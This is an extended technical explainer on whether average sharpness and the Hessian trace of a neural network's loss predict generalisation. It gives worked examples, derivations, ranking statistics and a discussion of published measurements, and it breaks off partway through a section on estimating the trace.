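# Average sharpness and the Hessian trace as measures of generalisation in neural networks

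## What are average sharpness and the Hessian trace, and what are they meant to predict?

Average sharpness and the Hessian trace measure how fast a trained neural network's error on its training data grows when its weights move away from their trained values. Average sharpness is the mean increase in error under random changes to the weights. The Hessian trace is the curvature of the error summed over all the weights. Researchers are interested in both because of a conjecture that flat networks, whose error grows slowly, do better on new data than sharp ones, whose error grows quickly. The conjecture is about three decades old, and *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, a 2026 review, still describes it as a widely discussed heuristic and the underlying relationship as subtle.

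### The generalisation gap

A neural network is a function whose output depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights and written together as $w$. Training changes the weights to reduce the training loss $L(w)$, the average error on a fixed set of examples. The goal is low error on other examples from the same source. The test loss, which is the average error on a test set kept out of training, estimates this error. The generalisation gap is the test loss minus the training loss.

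Studies measure the gap between training and test error in different ways. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, use the rate of wrong answers, while Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, use the loss. The two measures can give different results because a network that grows more confident in its mistakes has a higher test loss but the same number of wrong answers.

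A network that guesses at random on both sets has a gap of about zero, so a small gap alone does not show that a network performs well. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) therefore reserves the phrase "good generalization" for a small gap together with low training error. Jiang and colleagues deal with the problem by training every network to the same training loss threshold, so that a small gap among those networks does mean good performance on new data.

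Training loss alone cannot reveal the gap between a network's performance on training data and on new data. In the best-known demonstration, *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) replaced the true labels in an image dataset with random ones and trained standard networks on the result. The networks reached zero training error, but their test error was no better than chance. Their architecture, size and training method were the same as with the true labels. Two networks can therefore have the same training error when one has learned something general and the other has memorised noise, so telling them apart requires measuring some other quantity.

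A test set shows the size of each network's generalisation gap but doesn't explain it, and using the test set to guide training makes it unreliable as a test. A quantity computed from the weights and the training data would avoid both problems, if it works. Jiang and colleagues call such a quantity a complexity measure. Lower values should go with smaller gaps, and it must be calculated without held-out data. They hope a good measure will provide guarantees for safety-critical uses and guide the design of better models.

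### Curvature with two weights

Suppose a network had only two weights, $a$ and $b$, and its training loss were

$$L(a,b) = 2.5a^2 + 2ab + b^2.$$

The gradient is the list of slopes, one for each weight: $(5a+2b,\; 2a+2b)$. Both slopes are zero at $a=b=0$, which is the minimum. The Hessian $H$ is the table of second derivatives, that is, of how each slope changes as each weight changes:

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 2 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

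The 5 means that the slope along $a$ rises by 5 for each unit added to $a$. The 2s off the diagonal mean that moving one weight also changes the slope along the other, so the loss rises fastest along the direction $(2,1)$ rather than along either axis. Multiplying $H$ by $(2,1)$ gives $(12,6)$, which is six times the original vector, so 6 is an eigenvalue of $H$. The other eigenvalue is 1, along $(1,-2)$. A step of length $r$ from the minimum along one of these directions raises the loss by half the eigenvalue times $r^2$. For a step of 0.1, that is 0.03 in the steep direction and 0.005 in the shallow one.

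The trace is the sum of the diagonal entries, $5+2=7$. It also equals the sum of the eigenvalues, $6+1$, as it does for every Hessian. The trace therefore adds up the curvature over all directions, but computing it requires only the diagonal entries. For a network with a million weights, that is a million of the trillion entries in the full Hessian.

### Average sharpness and worst-case sharpness

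To get the average sharpness, add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every weight, record the rise in training loss, and average over many draws of the noise $\varepsilon$:

$$S_\sigma(w) = \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[L(w+\varepsilon)\big] - L(w).$$

In the example with $\sigma = 0.1$, the squares $a^2$ and $b^2$ each average 0.01 and the product $ab$ averages zero, so the average sharpness is $0.025 + 0.01 = 0.035$. This is $\sigma^2/2$ times the trace. The same relation holds approximately for other smooth losses when the noise is small, but larger noise can move the weights to where the loss is no longer close to quadratic. The noise scale is part of the definition, so a network's average sharpness depends on $\sigma$.

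*A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) calls this quantity average-case sharpness. Cheng and colleagues divide it by $\sigma^2$ and call it the finite-scale Hessian trace. Both use adaptive noise, whose size on each weight is proportional to that weight's magnitude. *Low-Pass Filtering SGD for Recovering Flat Optima* (Bisla, Wang and Choromanska, 2022) does not subtract the loss at the original weights, and treats the average as the loss surface after a Gaussian blur. Leaving out the subtraction makes little difference in the paper's main comparison, where every network had a training loss of about 0.01.

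The main alternative is worst-case sharpness, the largest rise in loss from any change of weights within a given size $\rho$:

$$\max_{\|\varepsilon\| \le \rho} L(w+\varepsilon) - L(w).$$

In the example with $\rho = 0.1$, the worst-case rise is 0.03, reached along $(2,1)$. This is less than the average sharpness of 0.035 because noise of 0.1 on each of two weights moves the pair by about 0.14. If every random change had length exactly 0.1, the mean rise would be 0.0175. At equal lengths, the worst case is always at least as large as the average, and *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?* (2022) argues from this that the average gives the tighter bound on generalisation error. The mismatch in length grows with the number of weights. With a million weights, noise of only 0.001 on each produces a change of length about 1. A value of $\sigma$ in one paper therefore can't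 be compared directly with a value of $\rho$ in another.

At a minimum, and for small $\rho$, worst-case sharpness is $\rho^2/2$ times the top eigenvalue, which is the curvature in the steepest direction. Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that away from a minimum, worst-case sharpness mostly reflects the size of the gradient. This doesn't happen with average sharpness, because the noise is as likely to go up the slope as down it, so the gradient's effects cancel.

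The trace and the top eigenvalue can rank two networks in opposite orders. A minimum with Hessian eigenvalues 6 and 1 has a larger top eigenvalue than one with eigenvalues 4 and 4, but a smaller trace (7 versus 8). The two measures could easily disagree on real networks too. In *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016) sampled the loss around their sharp solutions and found that it rose steeply only within a small subspace, about 5% of the whole space, and was fairly flat in most other directions.

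### Where the idea came from

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber linked flatness to overfitting in *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima* (1994). The weights at a sharp minimum must be specified with high precision, while many of those at a flat minimum can be specified roughly, which takes fewer bits. Under the minimum description length principle, the best hypothesis is the one with the shortest description, so a network that takes fewer bits to describe should overfit less. Their algorithm looked for the largest box in weight space within which the training error stayed tolerable. On a small noisy classification task with 200 training points, ten ordinary networks had error rates between 1.10 and 1.37 percentage points above that of the best possible rule. Ten networks trained for flatness from the same starting weights were at most 0.25 points above it. The longer journal version,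 *Flat Minima* (1997), defines a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space where the error stays roughly constant.

Keskar and colleagues brought the idea into deep learning with a practical puzzle. Networks train on batches of examples, and practitioners had noticed that very large batches gave worse test results at a similar training loss. The group trained six networks with batches of 256 and again with batches of a tenth of the training set, then compared worst-case sharpness within a small box around each solution. The large-batch solutions came out sharper every time, by factors from about 9 to 220 at the larger of the two box sizes. For a deep convolutional network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, test accuracy fell from 63.1% to 57.8% while their sharpness score went from 13 to 422. (They use "generalization gap" for this drop between small and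 large batches, which is not the gap defined above.)

The average-case version became prominent a year later. In *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning*, Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2017) objected that changing the scale of the weights can artificially raise or lower worst-case sharpness, so it cannot guarantee anything by itself. They proposed using average sharpness, which they called expected sharpness, as one of two terms in a PAC-Bayes bound, a guarantee on the test loss of a randomly perturbed network. The other term grows with the size of the weights, and the two have to be read together. Researchers now test the prediction on new training methods. *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability* (2026), for example, tests it on Muon, a recent optimiser, and calls it the "Flat Minima Hypothesis".

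### Scoring a measure with Kendall's τ

Most of these tests come down to ranking. Take four networks, with made-up numbers:

| Network | Average sharpness | Generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| D | 0.30 | 0.40 |

Four networks make six pairs. In five of those pairs, the sharper network has the larger gap. In the other, B and C, C is sharper but has the smaller gap. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs in agreement minus the share in disagreement, here $5/6 - 1/6 \approx 0.67$. It is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and about zero for unrelated ones. Some papers instead report a contradiction ratio, the share of pairs in the wrong order, which here is one in six, or 17%. Without ties it equals $(1-\tau)/2$, so it is about 50% for unrelated rankings.

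τ depends only on the order of the values, so it would be the same if D's gap were 4 instead of 0.40, or if every sharpness value were multiplied by the same positive constant. Average sharpness and the Hessian trace therefore have the same τ whenever one is a constant positive multiple of the other.

Bisla and colleagues count any τ above 0.35 as a strong correlation, but a τ of 0.35 means that about a third of all pairs are in the wrong order. Jiang and colleagues considered a hypothetical measure that reflects a network's depth and is otherwise random. It would score 0.362 on their collection of networks, which is above that threshold. To correct for this, they compute τ only among networks that differ in a single hyperparameter (a setting such as depth or batch size, fixed before training), then average over the hyperparameters. This lowers the depth measure's score to 0.11.

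### Predicting, causing and regularising

The phrase "flat minima generalise better" is often used for three different claims: that a sharpness measure correctly ranks networks by how well they generalise, that flatness causes the generalisation gap to be small, and that lowering the measure during training improves generalisation. Evidence for any one of these claims supports the others less than it appears to.

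The claim that sharpness ranks networks by how well they generalise has a strong and a weak form. The strong form, set out by Andriushchenko and colleagues, is that sharpness correlates highly with generalisation across all networks, sharp and flat. The weak form is only that the flattest networks generalise well, while sharper ones may do well or badly. A low rank correlation τ is evidence against the strong form but doesn't rule out the weak one.

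A measure can also rank networks correctly without any causal link to generalisation, when a single hyperparameter changes both the measure and the generalisation gap. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2022) found what looks very much like an example in *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization*. They trained an image network at a range of learning rates (the size of each training step). With batches of 100, higher learning rates lowered the top eigenvalue and raised test accuracy, as a causal link would predict. With batches of 5,000, higher learning rates still lowered the top eigenvalue, but test accuracy levelled off. When they raised batch size and learning rate in proportion, keeping both small, the top eigenvalue fell and test accuracy did not change. So lowering the top eigenvalue is not enough to improve generalisation. They did not measure the trace, so this result may not apply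 to it.

A more direct test is to change a network's flatness and measure the effect on the generalisation gap. In *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, Han, Adilova and Petzka (2025) added a penalty that drove networks away from flat solutions, and those networks began to generalise later than usual. They concluded that flatness, measured in a way that accounts for the size of the weights, is potentially necessary for generalisation.

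Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, questions whether the penalty acted on flatness. Adding the same vector to every row of a classifier's last layer leaves all its predictions unchanged, but it can change Han and colleagues' proxy for flatness without limit. Even ordinary conventions for writing down the same classifier double the proxy on average. In 45 paired tests, Opazo applied one step of the penalty to copies of a network that made identical predictions. When the copies differed by a large shift of this kind, their predictions no longer matched after the step. The objection seems right, and it means that the penalty affected generalisation, but not necessarily through flatness.

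On the third claim, Cheng and colleagues use weight decay to warn that a quantity may be worth penalising and still be a poor predictor. Weight decay penalises the squared size of the weights, and it often improves test performance. Yet the size of the weights is not always a reliable way to compare networks, because in many networks one can double the weights of one layer and halve those of the next without changing the function.

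If penalising a measure fails to improve generalisation, that result is also inconclusive. Jiang and colleagues note that the penalty may make training harder, so that the measure never comes down. Or the training method may already keep the measure low, leaving little for the penalty to change. Nobody can switch off that built-in tendency to run a clean comparison, so they studied correlations with careful controls instead.

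## When is average sharpness a multiple of the Hessian trace?

Average sharpness equals a fixed multiple of the Hessian trace when the training loss is quadratic, as in the two-weight example, where the multiple was $\sigma^2/2$. A real network's loss is not quadratic, so the relation is approximate. The approximation is accurate when the curvature is roughly constant over the region the noise covers. When the curvature changes a lot there, the two quantities can rank networks in opposite orders.

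### The second-order expansion

Take a single change of the weights, $\varepsilon$. Taylor's theorem gives the loss at the new weights as

$$L(w+\varepsilon) = L(w) + g^\top \varepsilon + \tfrac12\, \varepsilon^\top H \varepsilon + R(\varepsilon),$$

where $g$ is the gradient at $w$, $H$ is the Hessian at $w$, and the remainder $R$ collects everything of third order and above. Subtracting $L(w)$ and averaging over the noise turns the left side into average sharpness. That leaves three averages to work out on the right.

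The gradient term averages to zero for any noise with mean zero, because the gradient is a fixed vector and the average of $g^\top\varepsilon$ is $g^\top$ times the average of $\varepsilon$. This holds whatever the gradient is, so the weights do not have to be at a minimum. In the two-weight example, the gradient at $a=1$, $b=0$ is $(5,2)$. Noise of $\sigma=0.1$ raises the loss there from 2.5 to an average of 2.535, the same rise of 0.035 as at the minimum. Worst-case sharpness with $\rho=0.1$, by contrast, goes from 0.03 at the minimum to about 0.57 at this point, nearly all of it from the slope.

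The quadratic term, written out, is a sum over pairs of weights:

$$\varepsilon^\top H\varepsilon = \sum_{i,j} H_{ij}\,\varepsilon_i\varepsilon_j .$$

The average of $\varepsilon_i\varepsilon_j$ is the entry $C_{ij}$ of the noise covariance matrix $C$, so the average of the whole sum is $\sum_{i,j} H_{ij}C_{ij}$, which is the trace of $CH$. Average sharpness is therefore

$$\tfrac12\operatorname{tr}(CH) + \mathbb{E}[R(\varepsilon)].$$

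If the noise on different weights is uncorrelated and has the same variance $\sigma^2$ for every weight, the off-diagonal entries of $C$ are zero and each diagonal entry is $\sigma^2$, so $\operatorname{tr}(CH) = \sigma^2\operatorname{tr}(H)$.

Nothing so far requires Gaussian noise. Only the mean and the covariance matter at second order, so other kinds of noise give the same trace with a different constant in front:

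| Noise on $d$ weights | Variance on each weight | Average sharpness to second order |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, standard deviation $\sigma$ | $\sigma^2$ | $\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\operatorname{tr}(H)$ |
| Uniform on a sphere of radius $r$ | $r^2/d$ | $\frac{r^2}{2d}\operatorname{tr}(H)$ |
| Uniform in a ball of radius $r$ | $r^2/(d+2)$ | $\frac{r^2}{2(d+2)}\operatorname{tr}(H)$ |

On the sphere, every change has squared length $r^2$, so by symmetry the mean squared change in each of the $d$ weights is $r^2/d$. In the ball, changes can be shorter than $r$, and the mean squared length is $r^2d/(d+2)$. In the two-weight example, a ball of radius 0.1 gives an average sharpness of 0.00875, half that of a sphere of the same radius. With adaptive noise, the variance on weight $i$ is $\sigma^2w_i^2$, so average sharpness is $\sigma^2/2$ times the adaptive Hessian trace $\sum_i w_i^2H_{ii}$ rather than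 the ordinary trace.

Papers state these constants differently. *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?* proves that average sharpness on the sphere, divided by $\rho^2$, approaches $\operatorname{tr}(H)/2D$, where $D$ is the number of weights. The finite-scale trace of Cheng and colleagues approaches half the adaptive trace. Both results are cases of the expansion above.

When networks differ in size, the choice of constant can change which one is sharper. Suppose one network has a million weights and a trace of 100, and another has two million weights and a trace of 150. With small Gaussian noise of the same $\sigma$, the second network is sharper, in the ratio 150 to 100. With a small sphere of the same radius, the first is sharper, in the ratio 100 to 75, because the constant $r^2/2d$ is half as large for the second. So for the sphere, average sharpness is the same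 constant times the trace only among networks with the same number of weights.

### How large is the error?

The relation holds in the limit of small noise if the loss has a second derivative at $w$. With Gaussian noise, a few draws land very far from $w$, so the loss must also not grow so fast that these draws dominate the average. Polynomial growth satisfies this mild condition.

Knowing the limit does not say how quickly the error shrinks, and a rate needs a smoother loss. Andriushchenko and colleagues assume three derivatives and get an error of order $\rho^3$, where $\rho$ is their noise scale. For Gaussian noise the third-order terms in fact cancel, for the same reason as the gradient term: every change $\varepsilon$ is as likely as $-\varepsilon$. The first correction is then of fourth order. Write $\Delta L$ for the sum of the second derivatives of $L$ along each weight. This sum,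 the Laplacian, is the Hessian trace regarded as a function of the weights. For a smooth enough loss,

$$S_\sigma(w) = \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\Delta L(w) + \frac{\sigma^4}{8}\,\Delta^2 L(w) + O(\sigma^6),$$

where $\Delta^2L$ is the Laplacian applied twice. It measures how the trace itself curves as the weights move. If the trace rises in all directions away from $w$, the correction is positive and the trace at $w$ gives too low an estimate of average sharpness.

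For a quadratic loss, the Hessian is the same everywhere, so the $\Delta^2L$ term and all later terms are zero and the relation is exact at any $\sigma$. It stays exact if the loss also has cubic terms, since these average out. Otherwise, the correction is much smaller than the main term when $\sigma^2$ is much smaller than $4\,\Delta L/\Delta^2L$. This threshold depends on the loss, so no single value of $\sigma$ is small enough for every network.

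The accuracy of the expansion also depends on the number of weights. The squared length of the noise is a sum of $d$ squares that average $\sigma^2$ each, so the noise has length about $\sigma\sqrt d$. In a large network almost every draw is very close to this length, which is why Gaussian noise and a sphere of radius $\sigma\sqrt d$ are nearly interchangeable. Doubling the width of every layer roughly quadruples the number of weights, so the same $\sigma$ moves the wider network about twice as far from its trained weights, and the expansion can be poor for the wide network even when it is accurate for the narrow one.

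The published error bounds depend on the number of weights, $d$, though not always explicitly. In *Noise Stability Optimization for Flat Minima with Optimal Convergence Rates*, Ju, Li and Zhang (2023) assume that the Hessian changes at a limited rate as the weights move, and bound the error by a constant times $\sigma^3$. Their proof uses the average cubed length of the noise, which is about $(\sigma\sqrt d)^3$, so the constant includes a factor of $d^{3/2}$, or a billion for a network with a million weights. Real errors may be far below the bound, but the bound alone doesn't justify the expansion at the noise scales people use in practice.

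### An exact formula for any noise scale

For Gaussian noise, average sharpness also has a formula with no remainder. Let the smoothed loss $L_s(w)$ be the average of $L$ at $w$ plus Gaussian noise of variance $s$ on every weight. Then $L_0(w)$ is the ordinary training loss, and $L_{\sigma^2}(w)$ is the average loss in the definition of average sharpness. Average sharpness is the difference $L_{\sigma^2}(w) - L_0(w)$, so we can find it by integrating the derivative of $L_s(w)$ with respect to $s$ from $0$ to $\sigma^2$.

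Price's theorem supplies this. It states that when the covariance of a Gaussian variable changes, the average of a function of that variable changes at a rate of half the average Hessian. *A Stein Identity for q-Gaussians with Bounded Support* (2026) gives a proof for functions with two continuous derivatives whose gradient and Hessian have finite average size under the noise. Raising the variance on all weights together gives

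$$\frac{d}{ds}L_s(w) = \tfrac12\operatorname{tr}\nabla^2L_s(w),$$

and adding up the changes from $s=0$ to $s=\sigma^2$ gives

$$S_\sigma(w) = \frac12\int_0^{\sigma^2}\operatorname{tr}\nabla^2L_s(w)\,ds .$$

The middle equation is the heat equation, with loss in place of temperature and noise variance in place of time. Smoothing spreads the loss over weight space as heat spreads through a solid.

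The Hessian of the smoothed loss at $w$ is the average of the ordinary Hessians at the noisy weights around $w$. Average sharpness divided by $\sigma^2/2$ is therefore exactly the Hessian trace averaged over a neighbourhood of $w$ and over all noise variances from zero to $\sigma^2$. The name "finite-scale Hessian trace" thus fits at every noise scale. Average sharpness is a multiple of the trace at $w$ when this average equals the trace at $w$.

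A weaker condition is enough for ranking networks. If the ratio of average sharpness to the Hessian trace is the same for every network, both measures rank them in the same order. The rankings differ only when the ratio varies more between networks than the traces do.

### Two networks that change places

The smallest example of a reversal needs only one weight. Let the losses of two networks be

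$$A(w) = \tfrac12w^2 + w^4, \qquad B(w) = w^2,$$

with both trained to the minimum at $w=0$. The second derivatives there are 1 for A and 2 for B, so by the trace, A is the flatter network.

The second derivative of B is 2 everywhere. For A it is $1+12w^2$, which is small at the bottom and grows quickly on the way up. Averaged over noise of variance $s$ it becomes $1+12s$, and the exact formula then gives an average sharpness of $\sigma^2/2+3\sigma^4$ for A and $\sigma^2$ for B:

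| $\sigma$ | A | B | Flatter network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0053 | 0.0100 | A |
| 0.3 | 0.0693 | 0.0900 | A |
| 0.5 | 0.3125 | 0.2500 | B |
| 1.0 | 3.5000 | 1.0000 | B |

The ranking reverses where $3\sigma^4=\sigma^2/2$, at $\sigma=\sqrt{1/6}\approx0.41$. Both rankings are correct, because A is flatter near the minimum but steeper farther out, and a larger $\sigma$ gives more weight to the steeper region. Anyone who uses average sharpness to report that one network is flatter than another has to give the noise scale, because the ranking may reverse at a different scale.

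With many weights, the switch can come at a $\sigma$ much smaller than 0.41. Suppose we replace $w^2$ in both losses by the squared length of a vector of $d$ weights, and $w^4$ by the square of that. A is still flatter by the trace, $d$ against $2d$. The average of the fourth-power term is now $d(d+2)\sigma^4$, because each weight's noise adds to the curvature along all the others, and the order switches at $\sigma^2=1/(2(d+2))$. With a million weights, that is a $\sigma$ of about 0.0007. The length of the noise vector at the switch is about 0.7, not far from the 0.41 of the one-weight case, so in this example the switch depends on that length rather than on the noise on each weight.

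The result is different if the weights do not interact. If A has a separate term $w_i^4$ for each weight, each average sharpness is $d$ times its one-weight value. The switch then stays at $\sigma\approx0.41$ however many weights there are, even when the noise has a length of about 400. A real network lies somewhere between these extremes. Its weights certainly interact to some extent, because weights in successive layers multiply each other, but we cannot tell from the number of weights alone how small $\sigma$ has to be.

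### Curvature that the trace leaves out

In the example of A and B, the next term of the expansion repairs the error completely. Sometimes no number of further terms helps. Consider the loss

$$L(w)=\max(0,\;|w|-0.1)$$

at $w=0$. It is zero between $-0.1$ and $0.1$ and rises with slope 1 outside. The trace at $w=0$ is zero, and so is every higher derivative, so the expansion predicts an average sharpness of zero to any order.

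With $\sigma=0.1$, the noise lands outside the flat stretch about 32% of the time, and when it does, it overshoots the edge by 0.053 on average. The average sharpness is the product of these, about 0.017. It falls to about 0.0009 at $\sigma=0.05$ and about $2\times10^{-9}$ at $\sigma=0.02$. This is consistent with the theorem about small noise, because average sharpness does fall to zero faster than $\sigma^2$. But the theorem is useful only when the noise is well inside the flat stretch, and the derivatives at $w=0$ don't determine how wide that stretch is.

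This loss has curvature only at its two kinks, $\pm0.1$, where the slope jumps by 1. The second derivative at each kink is a Dirac delta, an infinitely tall and narrow spike with an area of 1. Price's theorem in its usual form does not cover such functions. *A general version of Price's theorem* (2017) extends it to tempered distributions, which include both functions with kinks and the spikes in their derivatives, so the exact formula holds here too. Because the noise spreads draws across the kinks, the smoothed loss has positive curvature at $w=0$, and integrating that curvature gives 0.017 again.

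The mismatch is larger if training ends exactly on a kink. For $L(w)=|w|$ at $w=0$, the Hessian does not exist, and average sharpness is about $0.8\sigma$. Average sharpness here grows in proportion to $\sigma$ rather than $\sigma^2$, so no multiple of any trace can match it.

### Why this matters for ReLU networks

The loss above is the sum of two rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU takes an input $x$ and outputs $\max(0,x)$. Many neural networks have ReLUs between their layers of weights, so their losses have a very large number of kinks, one wherever the input to some ReLU crosses zero for some training example.

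A standard way of splitting the Hessian shows where the missing curvature belongs. Let $z$ be the outputs of the network, $J$ the matrix of their first derivatives with respect to the weights, and $H_z$ the second derivative of the loss with respect to the outputs. For each training example,

$$H = J^\top H_z J \;+\; \nabla_zL\cdot\nabla^2_wz .$$

The first part, the Gauss-Newton matrix, is the Hessian we would get if we replaced the network with its linear approximation at the current weights. The second part comes from the network's nonlinearity. It multiplies the error signal $\nabla_zL$, the gradient of the loss with respect to the outputs, by the second derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. Dauphin, Agarwala and Mobahi (2024) call this part the Nonlinear Modeling Error matrix in *Neglected Hessian Component Explains Mysteries in Sharpness Regularization*. Researchers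 often drop it because it vanishes when the network fits its training data perfectly and the error signal is zero.

In a ReLU network, the second part also drops out of the trace before the data are fitted. Its diagonal entries depend on the second derivative of the ReLU, which is zero everywhere except at the kink, where it is undefined and software uses zero. Dauphin and colleagues call this "missing curvature". As long as no unit switches on or off, the output of a plain ReLU network is a straight-line function of any single weight, so its second derivative along that weight is zero. This is no longer true with normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside many networks. Without them, the Hessian trace that software computes for a ReLU network equals the Gauss-Newton trace.

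Average sharpness has no such restriction, because noise switches units on and off. This switching can even make average sharpness negative. For example, suppose a single ReLU has output $\max(0,w-0.1)$, a target of 1, and the loss $\tfrac12(\text{output}-1)^2$. At $w=0$ the unit is off, the loss is 0.5, and both the slope and the second derivative are zero. Moving $w$ past 0.1 switches the unit on and brings the output closer to the target. With $\sigma=0.1$, average sharpness is about $-0.008$. The Gauss-Newton part contributes $+0.0004$ through the draws in which the unit is on, and the kink contributes $-0.0083$, since the error signal there is $-1$. This fits Dauphin and colleagues' description of the second part as information about exploration, meaning what the network would gain or lose if different units were active.

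The effect also remains when the network fits the training data perfectly. The error signal is then zero at the trained weights, but average sharpness depends on the curvature at the noisy weights around them. The fit is no longer perfect there, so the error signal is not zero, and kinks that the noise crosses can raise or lower the average.

A smooth activation function does not necessarily solve the problem. GELU, which is common in language models, has almost the same shape as ReLU but bends gradually. Dauphin and colleagues study the functions $x\,\Phi(\beta x)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution of a standard Gaussian. Setting $\beta=1$ gives GELU, and letting $\beta$ grow gives ReLU. The second derivative is large only within about $1/\beta$ of zero, where its height is about $\beta$, and its total area is always 1. As $\beta$ increases, the same amount of curvature is squeezed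 into a narrower strip, so a unit's input is less likely to fall inside the strip, but the second derivative is larger when it does.

Whether average sharpness is a multiple of the Hessian trace depends on how the distance over which the curvature changes compares with the reach of the noise, not on smoothness itself. Replacing both ReLUs in the loss $\max(0,|w|-0.1)$ by the smooth version with $\beta=100$ gives a function with derivatives of every order at every point. Its second derivative at $w=0$ is still practically zero (about $10^{-18}$ in size), while average sharpness at $\sigma=0.1$ is still about 0.016.

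Dauphin and colleagues also have evidence that the missing curvature matters in practice. They trained image classifiers with an added penalty on the length of the gradient, a method whose update steps involve the Hessian. Without the penalty, ReLU and GELU networks both reached 76.8% test accuracy on ImageNet. Strengthening the penalty up to 0.1 raised GELU's accuracy, but over a similar range it lowered ReLU's. To isolate the cause, they gave ReLU an artificial bell-shaped second derivative and set GELU's to zero, without changing the outputs or first derivatives. The penalty became more effective for ReLU and less effective for GELU. This shows that two networks with nearly the same function can have Hessians that differ in ways that affect training, though the experiment was not about measuring sharpness.

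### When the Gauss-Newton part is small too

The Gauss-Newton part has its own way of understating average sharpness in classifiers. Most of them train on cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right class. As that probability approaches 1, $H_z$ approaches zero, and so does the trace. With two classes, let $m$ be the margin, the score of the right class minus the score of the wrong one. For a confident network the loss on an example is close to $e^{-m}$. If the margin is a linear function of the weights, Gaussian weight noise gives it Gaussian noise of some variance $v$. The average rise in $e^{-m}$ is then

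$$e^{-m}\left(e^{v/2}-1\right),$$

while the trace term is only $e^{-m}\,v/2$. The true rise is 1.3 times the trace term at $v=1$ and 3.2 times at $v=4$. If the noise is on the final layer only, each of the two scores has its own weights and so its own independent noise, and $v$ is $2\sigma^2$ times the squared length of the example's input to that layer. Two networks with inputs of different lengths can therefore have different ratios at the same $\sigma$, which is just the condition under which rankings may change.

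The Gauss-Newton matrix also explains why worst-case sharpness gives the trace in one case. For a network with one output that fits its data perfectly, the Hessian of the loss on a single example has only one nonzero eigenvalue, so its top eigenvalue equals its trace. Averaging the worst-case sharpness of each example therefore gives, for small $\rho$, $\rho^2/2$ times the mean of their traces, which is the trace of the whole Hessian. *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?* proves this limit. The worst case over all examples together gives the top eigenvalue of the whole Hessian instead, because the same change of weights applies to every example.

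### A measurement on three networks

How good the approximation is for trained networks is an empirical question, and Ju and colleagues tested it directly. They used a small two-layer network for recognising handwritten digits, the language model BERT-Base on a sentence classification task, and a two-layer graph network that labels the nodes of a graph. BERT started from pretrained weights, so it is the one fine-tuned network of the three, while the other two started from random weights. All three trained until the training loss was close to zero. The group then added Gaussian noise 100 times at each of six noise scales, averaged the rise in training loss, and compared it with $\sigma^2/2$ times an estimate of the Hessian trace. These are the results at the smallest and largest $\sigma$ for each network:

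| Network | $\sigma$ | Measured average sharpness | $\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\operatorname{tr}(H)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.020 | 0.0122 | 0.0096 |
| Digits | 0.030 | 0.0258 | 0.0218 |
| BERT-Base | 0.0070 | 0.0083 | 0.0095 |
| BERT-Base | 0.0080 | 0.0147 | 0.0124 |
| Graph | 0.040 | 0.0297 | 0.0278 |
| Graph | 0.050 | 0.0482 | 0.0434 |

Ju and colleagues report a relative error within 3% for all three networks. Their figure is a relative residual sum of squares, which is smaller than the typical error because it compares squared errors with squared values. It is 2.74% for the digits network, 1.03% for BERT and 2.16% for the graph network. Taking square roots gives typical errors of about 17%, 10% and 15%. For the digits network at $\sigma=0.020$, the trace term is 21% below the measured value. The approximation gets the size of average sharpness right, but if two networks' traces differ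 by 10%, the one with the larger trace could easily have the lower average sharpness.

The growth with $\sigma$ is a stricter test, since the trace term must grow as $\sigma^2$. The digits and graph networks pass it: from the smallest to the largest $\sigma$, their average sharpness grows by factors of 2.1 and 1.6, against predictions of 2.25 and 1.56. BERT's grows by a factor of 1.77 against a prediction of 1.31, which is closer to a fourth power of $\sigma$ than to a square. The measured values start below the trace term and end above it, so the good agreement near $\sigma=0.0075$ seems to occur because the two curves cross there, rather than because the loss is quadratic. Sampling error may explain part of the excess growth, since the reported spread is 0.003 to 0.005 at each $\sigma$. But if that is the spread of single draws, the averages over 100 draws are about ten times more precise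 and the steep growth is real.

BERT has the smallest $\sigma$ of the three networks, but its total noise is not the smallest because it has about 110 million weights. A $\sigma$ of 0.008 moves BERT's weights a distance of about 84, while a $\sigma$ of 0.030 moves the digits network's roughly 100,000 weights less than 10. Higher-order terms could plausibly appear first in the network that the noise moves furthest, but three networks are too few to establish a pattern.

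The tested ranges of $\sigma$ are also narrow. The largest value is 1.5 times the smallest for the digits network, 1.25 times for the graph network and 1.14 times for BERT. Studies of generalisation often use much more noise. Cheng and colleagues use adaptive noise with $\sigma$ up to 0.5, which makes the typical change half as long as the weight vector. At that scale, the finite-scale trace and the Hessian trace differ greatly in how well they predict the generalisation gap.

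## How is each quantity computed, and how large are the errors?

Both quantities are averages over random vectors, so researchers estimate them from a limited number of draws. Estimating average sharpness requires only the loss at weights with random noise added, while estimating the Hessian trace requires second derivatives but not the full Hessian.

### Two sampling algorithms

Average sharpness can be estimated by applying its definition with a limited number of noise draws. Each draw requires one forward pass (a run of the training data through the network) and no derivatives. Bisla and colleagues used ordinary Gaussian noise at $\sigma=0.01$, and Cheng and colleagues used adaptive noise at several values of $\sigma$.

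The usual method for the trace is Hutchinson's estimator. Draw a probe, a random vector $z$ whose entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and compute

$$z^\top Hz=\sum_{i,j}H_{ij}z_iz_j .$$

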